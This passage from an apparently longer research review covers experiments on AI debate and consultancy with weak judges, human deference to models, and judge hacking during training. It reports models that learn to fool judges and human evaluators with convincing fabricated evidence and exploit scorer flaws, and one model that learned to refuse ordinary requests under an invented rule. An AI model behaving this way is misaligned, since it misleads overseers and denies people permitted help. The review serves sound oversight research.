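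The advocates' behaviour gives indirect support. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations. Arnesen and colleagues' debater quoted 96% more words in its speeches at the end of training than at the start. Their consultant quoted 70% fewer, though the amount varied so much between games that the drop was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. Both models faced the same judge with the same quotation labels, so checking quotations was not enough on its own to make evidence worth presenting.

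### How much of the gain is finding the evidence

These results suggest that debate helps here mainly because each answer has someone searching the story for evidence to support it. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, excerpts helped but arguments did not. Arnesen and colleagues found that one-turn debates, in which neither side can reply, produced verdicts as accurate as two-turn debates did. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, GPT-4-Turbo judged debates about as accurately after one or two rounds as after more, and weaker judges became less accurate as the debates went on.

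Judges of human debates were right more often than judges of human consultancies, even though they saw less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8%. Consultants quoted more per round than debaters, and their sessions lasted longer, averaging 4 rounds compared with 2.7. More evidence does little to help a judge if the person choosing it wants to hide the most important quotation.

The small role of refutation may partly reflect weak debaters. Human judges scored debaters from 1 to 5 on how well they engaged with their opponent's arguments, and gave humans 2.5 and GPT-4 only 1.6. In debates between GPT-4-Turbo advocates, the truthful side had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of the human judges' mistakes and had failed to answer its opponent properly in 26%. Better debaters might correct both faults, though dishonest debaters would improve too.

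Search is useful only if a short passage can settle the question. In 26% of those mistakes, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% the reader had to infer it from the story as a whole. Questions about a large scientific literature may often have answers of these kinds. Debate has also shown smaller gains on tasks where the judge can already see the whole problem.

### What the hidden story leaves out

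The experiments provide little evidence about the errors that do the most harm in the earlier models, which occur when a judge already believes something false. Judges who have not read a story usually have no opinion about it. In 91% of the debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The researchers note that they did not test judges with strong prior views.

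*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on disputed factual claims. It used human judges and language models, some of which played people with particular backgrounds. Every type of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 19 percentage points in one comparison. But accuracy in debate was still only about 70% for the human judges and for two ordinary model judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. These figures don't show how many of the errors were systematic.

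Helping a judge is also different from training an honest model. Michael points out that the experiments so far have made the supervisor more accurate, whereas the goal is to train models to give more accurate answers themselves. The advocates here defended whichever answer the researchers gave them. Even the debaters that learned to quote more evidence did so for both answers, because the reward for winning was the same for either one.

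## Debate and single advocacy before weak judges who can see the whole problem

A judge who can see the whole problem already has the evidence, unlike a judge who has not read the story and needs someone to find it. Such a judge only needs help checking the evidence, for instance by tracing a program or testing whether a proposed rule fits every example.

Such a judge could also skip the debate and copy the stronger model's answers. Suppose the judge gets 60% of questions right alone, the stronger model gets 75%, and a debate brings the judge to 70%. The debate helps, but copying would help more. Copying is useless for training, though, because a judge that accepts every answer rewards right and wrong ones equally.

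### Mixed results on nine tasks

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested debate on nine sets of two-choice questions. The judge saw everything the advocates saw in six of these sets, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and images. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the advocates, and four models judged the text questions.

On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant a side. Whether they did better with debate than alone depended on the judge. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters. GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.

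The researchers also looked at cases where the advocate argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right for 84% of these text questions. A judge who heard only a consultant was about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. With an opponent present, the judge accepted somewhat fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. This benefit is hard to see in overall accuracy because right answers are so common. At 84%, a judge who becomes 5 points less accurate on right answers has to become 26 points more accurate on wrong ones to keep the same overall accuracy.

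Extra rounds made no significant difference. Asking judges to reason before deciding either made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because they then followed their own weaker reasoning instead of the debaters'.

### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used the proposer–critic form of debate, but let the critic agree with the proposer's solution. After the critic takes a side, both make two rounds of speeches, and the judge accepts or rejects the solution. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, so the usual fairness objection to consultancy doesn't apply.

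The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid. The researchers avoided BigCodeBench, a popular coding test, after an automated review found faults in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. When a task's hidden tests contradict its instructions, a critic can truthfully say that a sound program will fail.

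They scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect",

F1 = 2 × (times the judge rightly gave the verdict) / (times the judge gave it + times it was the right verdict).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 2 × 60/(100 + 60) = 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.375. In the table, a point is 0.01 of macro-F1.

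| Advocates | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Wrong solutions accepted, as a share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7% → 18.5% |
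| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Where debate helped, false acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and false rejections did not rise. These percentages are shares of all solutions, most of which were correct, so a wrong solution's chance of earning the reward fell by more than 7 to 10 points. Gemini 3 Flash accepted about half of the wrong solutions without a critic and about 22% with one. Opus 4.5 accepted about 70% without a critic and 47% with one, so nearly half of its advocate's wrong solutions would still have earned the reward.

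Macro-F1 can also be higher for a judge simply because it accepts fewer solutions. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores 0.40. Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, and the researchers later reported that balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points in the same three pairs.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening. In the three pairs that gained, judges who saw only the solution and the opening reached the same verdict as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. More one-sided argument did not have the same effect. On code, the researchers gave two Qwen judges a pair of independent consultants, each defending its own solution. The larger judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller one got worse.

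### When the critic knows more than the judge

The researchers propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at recognising correct solutions than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Their counts of errors and their review of the judges' reasoning give these figures:

| Judge | Judge's errors, seeing only the solution | Critic's errors | Judge's errors after debate | Right verdicts with real checking, consultancy → debate |
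|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22% | 11% | 12% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 9% | 8% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 22% | 19% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 20% | 17% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 24% | 22% | 67% → 53% |

In one programming problem, the judge caught an error by checking a critic's claim. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a requested total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of nodes. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, ran through the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is higher than the number of nodes. The judge then tried three nodes, where the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, saw that the program would accept a requested total of 3, and rejected the program.

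gpt-oss-20B failed on a simpler problem. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic named that input, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge claimed that the program handled 0 as a special case, which it did not, and approved it with 99% confidence.

All five advocate models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, but the judges of two of them gained nothing, so this advantage alone is not enough for an advocate to help its judge.

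Five pairs are very few for testing an explanation. A measure unrelated to the result would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs highest, and the researchers had already found that two other measures did not predict which pairs would gain. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell from this comparison whether both are necessary. The researchers call the critic–judge gap a well-supported hypothesis within their experiments rather than a general law.

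A further experiment on the Qwen pair gives better evidence for the gap because it changed only the judge and kept the same debates. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had argued the debates, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score for consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score for debate stayed at about 0.84. One would expect this if debate raises a judge to roughly the critic's level, since a stronger judge starts closer to that level.

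The gain also depended on the judge's prompt, which originally included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a failing input. Removing those instructions raised the smaller judge's consultancy score and cut the gain to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The researchers didn't repeat either test on the ARC-AGI-2 pairs, so those gains may also depend on the prompt.

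### Does the judge add anything?

The evidence that judges need to check the critic is weaker. Claude Opus rated the judges' reasoning, and no person has yet confirmed its ratings. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after debate was within 3 points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge copied the critic. The researchers later found that judges were much less accurate when the critic was wrong, and concluded that much of the gain probably comes from judges approving the critic's verdict. But questions that a strong critic gets wrong are likely to be harder, so this lower accuracy doesn't prove that judges were copying.

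If judges mostly copy the critic, a designer who trusts the critic could use its verdict directly. The judge is there in case the critic can't be trusted, but this experiment did not include a dishonest critic. The critics gave their own opinions and were not trained to persuade the judge.

Critics sometimes raised false objections anyway. On code, they rejected a correct program in 3% to 11% of debates, often because they had traced the program incorrectly. On ARC-AGI-2, they rejected a correct solution in less than 2% of debates, perhaps because a false objection has to fit several worked examples that the judge can see. A critic rewarded for winning could therefore probably mislead a judge more easily on code.

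### Mathematics and a capability threshold

The researchers have since tested the three pairs from the code experiments on more than 700 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and for gpt-oss, but not for the smaller Qwen pair, so it has now helped in five of eight combinations of pair and subject. They describe a capability threshold that varies by subject. Judges below the threshold summarise the critic's argument, and make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do try to check it.

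A threshold that varies by subject would explain why gpt-oss-20B gained in mathematics but not in code. It might also explain why reasoning first did not help the judges in the 2024 experiments, if those judges were too weak for their own reasoning to be useful. But such a threshold can explain almost any pattern of gains after the fact. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure a judge's ability in a new subject and predict the result before running the debates.

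Debate's advantage in mathematics also depends on the baseline. gpt-oss-20B scored 0.75 after debate and 0.68 after consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution. The consultant's defence had lowered the judge's score, while debate left it unchanged. For the larger Qwen pair, the score was 0.69 after debate, higher than after consultancy (0.54) or with the solution alone (0.64).

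### People who know the model is usually right

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that, once a model is in use, its overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept its answer. That person usually knows that the model is right more often than not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how this knowledge affects human judges.

Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest among people who sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise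 deferred to the model.

A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without any skill at checking. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. If the model gets 70% right, including 70% of the questions the person doesn't know, the two together score 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 82%. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The message counts are only suggestive, since people probably ask more about questions they find hard. There was no such pattern on questions about long stories, where prior knowledge would not help.

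The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes a preliminary experiment with 192 people. Each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

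Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 69% without the arguments and to 73% with them. Copying the model's answers would have scored 75%. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and they made participants' stated probabilities less accurate on average. But they improved accuracy on the questions where the model was wrong.

People answered correctly in 72 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. So some people can cross-examine a model successfully, but not often enough to do better than copying its answers.

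On average, participants moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Half the difference, about 0.36, reflects what people learned about the particular question. Half the sum, about 1.16, measures deference, the pull towards the model's answer whether or not it is right. Deference of this size is roughly rational, since someone who knew only that the model was right three times out of four should move by ln 3, or about 1.10. It becomes a serious error when the model is less reliable than people assume, for instance because training has taught it to give wrong answers that people accept.

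In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 such questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The freelancers' accuracy was 73% with this help and 74% without it, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

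After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing is weak evidence for someone who doesn't know where to look, and GPT-4's suggested research questions often didn't help. On the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

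Neither experiment tested a debate in which the advocates could respond to each other, and expert judges might defer less. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a frontier model that chose its own answer and argued for it.

### Which of these errors an opponent can cancel

A judge who hears only one advocate tends to agree with it, whether or not it is right. When Opus 4.5 judged ARC-AGI-2 solutions, hearing the proposer's defence reduced its false rejections from 21% of verdicts to 2.5% but raised its false acceptances from 16% to 28%. A critic who disagrees with the proposer counteracts this tendency, but one who wrongly agrees strengthens it.

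A judge's deference to a trusted model also doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, but an opponent can't cancel it the way it can cancel a bias toward length, because only one debater can say that its answer is the one the model gave. If the judge knows which answer that is, the other side starts at a disadvantage. Designers could avoid this by hiding the model's own choice from the judge, as debates with randomly assigned sides do. That isn't possible when the judge has to evaluate a solution the model has just written.

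Failures of checking are truth-correlated, meaning that their effect depends on whether the proposer is right. In about 90% or more of the false acceptances on ARC-AGI-2, the judge had adopted the proposer's rule and tested it only in the way the proposer suggested. A correct rule would pass any test, so this habit helps only wrong rules. Similarly, a judge who can't follow sound objections to a program favours the proposer only when the program is faulty, since a correct program has none.

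A critic can correct such an error if it finds a better test and the judge can follow it. But at least 85% of the critics' own false acceptances also came from adopting the proposer's framing of the problem. In all five pairs, the critic and the judge came from the same developer, so they may share blind spots. A critic from another developer might notice flaws that both miss, though the judge might find its objections harder to follow.

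## One model trained against a fixed judge

Most of the advocates in these experiments had never practised against the judge they faced. Training gives a lone advocate thousands of chances to learn what a fixed judge accepts, so it comes closer to showing which strategy earns the most reward. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

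The model doesn't need to intend any deception or know which of its answers are wrong. In a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), it writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A wrong answer that the judge happens to accept earns as much as a right one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the strength of the push for an accepted answer in a group of eight as

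√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)),

where *q* is the share of the eight that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts only one of them, the push is about 2.5, and if it accepts seven, about 0.35. A trick that works on a question the model can't otherwise answer therefore gets a very strong push.

As with the invented judge who is fooled by a rare kind of lie, reward typically keeps rising while accuracy rises and then falls. If the model has little room to improve, accuracy stays flat or falls from the start.

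### People who approve more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human approval has this effect on people. One task used the QuALITY stories, but here the 35 freelancers who served as judges could read the text and had three minutes to choose between two answers. The other used programming problems, which 10 students judged. They had ten minutes and could run the program.

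During training, the models' reward came from automatic stand-ins, never from these people. The stand-in was a model that imitated earlier human verdicts on similar arguments, a model of general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots, or, for programs, a check that the program passed two simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
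|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitated verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. In the first row, judges choosing between two answers did worse than chance after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

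Before training, the model's defences of wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and the model made up more believable evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the judges' own tests, which the model had never seen. Judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. More time might have helped them, but the experiment didn't vary the time limit.

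### Mistakes that judges share

Since the stand-ins' weaknesses carried over to people, we would expect wrong answers that fool one language model to fool others. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with grade-school mathematics. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote answers and also judged them, without seeing the correct answers. The answer format left the model little room to reason, which kept its accuracy low.

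Two rounds of training raised the share of answers that passed from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. A judge that had become more lenient could produce the same figures, so Zhou also had the original, frozen judge score a sample of answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. The later wrong answers were no longer than the earlier ones and looked just as orderly, but their arithmetic was wrong.

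After training, judges from two other developers and a larger Qwen model also accepted more of the wrong answers. A panel that required judges from three developers to all accept an answer still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. Using this panel as the training reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. Training had steered the model towards answers on which the judges make the same errors, a danger already visible in Kohli's panel.

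When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution before deciding, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the model's. A stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, even when it supplied the training reward.

But this judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the model it was judging solved only about 20%. In an oversight game, the judge is usually the weaker of the two. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes itself, but it also rejects every right answer it couldn't find. On programming problems, writing their own solutions first helped the larger judges but slightly harmed the smallest, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

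### Does a stronger judge prevent hacking or delay it?

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on requests with no single correct answer. Their gold standard was a large model, gpt-oss-120b. They used its scores to teach smaller judges what to reward, and also used it to grade the trained models.

When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, most of the trained models reached the maximum reward from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores eventually fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but every model was hacking its judge by the end.

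Gold-standard scores kept rising when the judge reasoned before scoring, but one trained model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to fool a much stronger judge than the one it trained against. It refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and praised its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers, and all followed this pattern. On a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model scored 89.6% for creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two models did not do as well on that benchmark, so the result depends partly on which model is trained.

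Kenton and colleagues, who use the one-advocate game as the baseline for debate training, wrote that hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether the gap in ability between judge and model matters, or only the judge's own ability. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics against eight frozen judges, and measured each judge's ability by AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

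The table covers the smaller model, which started with 33% accuracy. A wrong answer counts as accepted if it scores above the level that 80% of right answers reached before training.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
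| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% |

Hacking went less far against better judges. Across the 12 pairings of model and judge, the correlation between AUC and the depth of hacking was −0.69, though with so few pairings the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14. The evidence on speed is weaker. In one planned comparison, the judge that was further ahead of its model was hacked 3.5 times sooner, contrary to the idea that the gap determines how quickly hacking happens. But Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically. The one judge smaller than its model was about as good as the model at the problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than their models.

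A control run that rewarded correct answers directly raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but made no clear difference to the smaller model's. The flat accuracy in the bottom row may therefore reflect the model's limits, though the falls in the other rows do not. In the second row, the judge ended up accepting every answer on the test problems from a model that was right 2% of the time, a gap of 98 points between acceptance and accuracy. This undermines Zhou's prediction that the gap stays below one minus the model's starting accuracy, which is 67 points here.

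After at most 150 steps of training, even the best judge accepted three times as many wrong answers as it had at the start. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, and some of their models' most effective tricks appeared only after 700 to 1,000. A judge that looks robust after a short run may therefore still be hacked in a longer one.

A stronger judge that merely accepts fewer wrong answers on average doesn't remove the dishonest optimum, because only the most persuasive wrong answer matters. Wrong answers that outscore honest ones become rarer and take longer to find.

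Training against a judge that has no reference answers can still work. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose stated probabilities match how often it is right. Training on this judge's reward alone raised a small Qwen3 model's score on a mathematics test by 4.65 points, and the gap between the reward and actual correctness stayed stable during training. The judge helped less than the true answers did on problems that the original model mostly failed. A model also has the most to gain from tricking the judge on hard problems like these.

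### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

A judge's score on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a judge that scored without reasoning agreed with the gold standard at 89.7 on a 100-point scale, but models trained against it still learned to hack it. A smaller reasoning judge, at 85.9, produced models whose gold-standard scores kept rising. A second reasoning judge of the same size, at 85.1, did not. The first did better because, unlike the second, it had learned from the gold standard's written reasoning, though part of its success came from answers that the gold standard also wrongly scored highly.

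Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which flaw in a judge a model would exploit first. Their judges only had to compare the model's answer with the correct one, yet some still accepted empty answers, such as a stray symbol or a bare claim to be right. A model can exploit this flaw only if it happens to give such answers. They therefore multiplied how often the model gives each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product exposure. Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. If 1% are of one kind and the judge accepts 90% of those, that kind earns about 2.3 rewards per step. If 4% are of a second kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, the second kind earns about 6.1, so the model should exploit it first.

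The small model almost never gave such answers on its own, so 14 kinds were planted in its fine-tuning data at different rates. Hacking occurred in 12 of 36 main runs. The first flaw exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six, and the highest frequency in two. The judge's overall accuracy predicted hacking worse than chance. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was hacked in all three of its runs on hard questions, while the 93.3% accurate model it was built from was hacked in one. No run on easy questions led to hacking, as expected, because the pressure to hack was weaker there.

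The model can switch from one flaw in the judge to another during training. Four runs were designed so that a common trick competed with one the judge accepted more often. In three of them, the model adopted the common trick first but had switched to the other by step 300. A trick's frequency determines which one the model uses first, but the judge's acceptance rate has more influence on which one it ends up using. Blocking a flaw that the model had exploited in an earlier run caused little delay. In two repeats, the model found another flaw only 10 and 20 steps later than it had found the first.

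Runs without planted answers showed no hacking, but this is weak evidence of safety. At the natural rate, the model would have earned fewer than ten rewards in 300 steps for answers like the planted ones. In the main runs, it earned at least 234 rewards from each of the flaws it exploited first before that exploit took hold.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure that needs only the judge. Their task has an exact answer key. Access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a model has to explain each decision. A program works out which features mattered and scores the explanation on whether it names all of those features and no others.

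They then trained a four-billion-parameter model against flawed versions of this scorer. Before training, they measured each scorer's selection error, the probability that it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, counting a tie as half an error.

| What the scorer rewards | Selection error | True quality after 150 steps (0.731 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right features | 0 | 0.871 |
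| Enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Naming the features that mattered, however many others are added | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The second and third rows show hacking. Neither scorer penalises extra features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. An explanation that names eight features when only three matter gets full marks from the second scorer, but its true score is about 0.55. The model's score from that scorer was 0.940 by the end of training.

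The last scorer has the highest selection error but did less damage, because it soon gave every answer full marks, which left the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Interpreting selection error therefore also requires knowing whether the scorer tends to overrate explanations and whether it still distinguishes between the model's answers. A language-model judge that ranked explanations in nearly the right order did no harm. In ten repeats with other models and settings, the second scorer always lowered true quality, and clearly in seven, but the size of the loss varied in ways Arunkumar and colleagues could not predict.

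### Errors that spread to new questions

A trick such as padding works on any question, whereas a judge's mistake about a single fact may affect only answers about that fact. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared the two in 814 training runs. Models with seven or eight billion parameters answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned half a point, and a rejected answer earned nothing.

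When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, and almost none of the effect carried over to new questions. The effect did carry over when a judge rejected correct answers across a whole category. In a training set of 750 questions, one strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A Llama model trained on its verdicts then refused, on new questions, to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before training. It could still name 94% of those capitals correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

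Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing only those 12 verdicts in a more lenient scorer. When the scorer accepted all 12 answers, the model refused 5% of the new capitals. When it rejected all 12, the model refused 90%. In a stricter version, rejecting four was enough to make the model refuse 85%. The rewards may explain why so few were enough. The training set had 17 questions of this kind, and the model got five wrong. If the scorer rejected those five answers and also four of the 12 correct ones, answering earned an average of 8/17, or 0.47 points, slightly less than the half point for "I don't know".

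False rejections can thus be as damaging as false acceptances when the advocate has a safe alternative and each question has only one right answer. A majority vote of five judges removed 85% to 95% of the category, because the judges shared the same bias against it. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem, because the model refused fewer questions of other kinds.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

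Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply similar reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. Even if the agents aren't trying to mislead anyone, training on reviewers' approval discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The remaining mistakes are then concentrated where review is weakest.

Suppose, for example, that an agent makes 90 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. Reviewers catch 87.5% of all mistakes. If training then removes four fifths of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones, reviewers catch only 68% of those that remain. Fewer mistakes get through than before, about 9 instead of 12.5, but anyone who still assumes that review catches 87.5% will trust the approved work too much. If training also teaches the agent new subtle mistakes, as happened in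 several of the experiments above, the number that get through can rise.

Human research is also selected for reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training selects for it more strongly. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers haven't learned to look for, and copies of one model may repeat the same mistake across many papers that seem to support each other. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure these effects, so it remains unknown how much worse AI research would be than human research.

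The results from Wen and colleagues fit the argument, since the model's programs contained fewer of the common errors that judges check for first after training. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than chance at spotting bad code from this model, which had learned to mislead through ordinary training, although it had been almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code.

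## Debaters trained against a fixed judge

When one model trains alone against a fixed judge, no other model is rewarded for exposing the tricks it learns to fool the judge. A critic that gets more reward when the judge rejects a solution has an incentive to expose them, but it can also learn its own. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a proposer and a critic together to see how these two effects balance.

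### Two roles for one model

The proposer solves a competition mathematics problem, the critic attacks the solution, and a judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The proposer and the critic split the reward in proportion to the votes. A single model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both roles under different instructions. It can reason privately in either role, and the judge sees only the text that follows.

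The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is a smaller model that stays frozen and can solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The proposer starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it, as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it. Only the final answer was supposed to count, but the researchers also instructed the judge to reject any solution that cites an advanced result without proving it, so a proposer with the right answer could lose for leaving out a proof.

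The researchers compared debate with a baseline that had the same judge but no critic, and with a control run that rewarded the proposer for matching the true answer. In the debate and baseline runs, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

### Measuring what the verdicts are worth

To track judge hacking, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

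(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts carry no information, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84%, and the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth is 0.61. If the proposer then finds a trick that makes the judge accept 69 right answers and 25 wrong ones, accuracy falls to 74% and the coefficient falls much further, to 0.29. The coefficient would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject most of the right answers, so it can be used to detect hacking by either side.

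The coefficient can change slightly without any hacking. For a judge that always accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, it is 0.62 when the proposer is right 65% of the time and 0.60 when the proposer is right 75% of the time.

### A slightly higher peak and no fall afterwards

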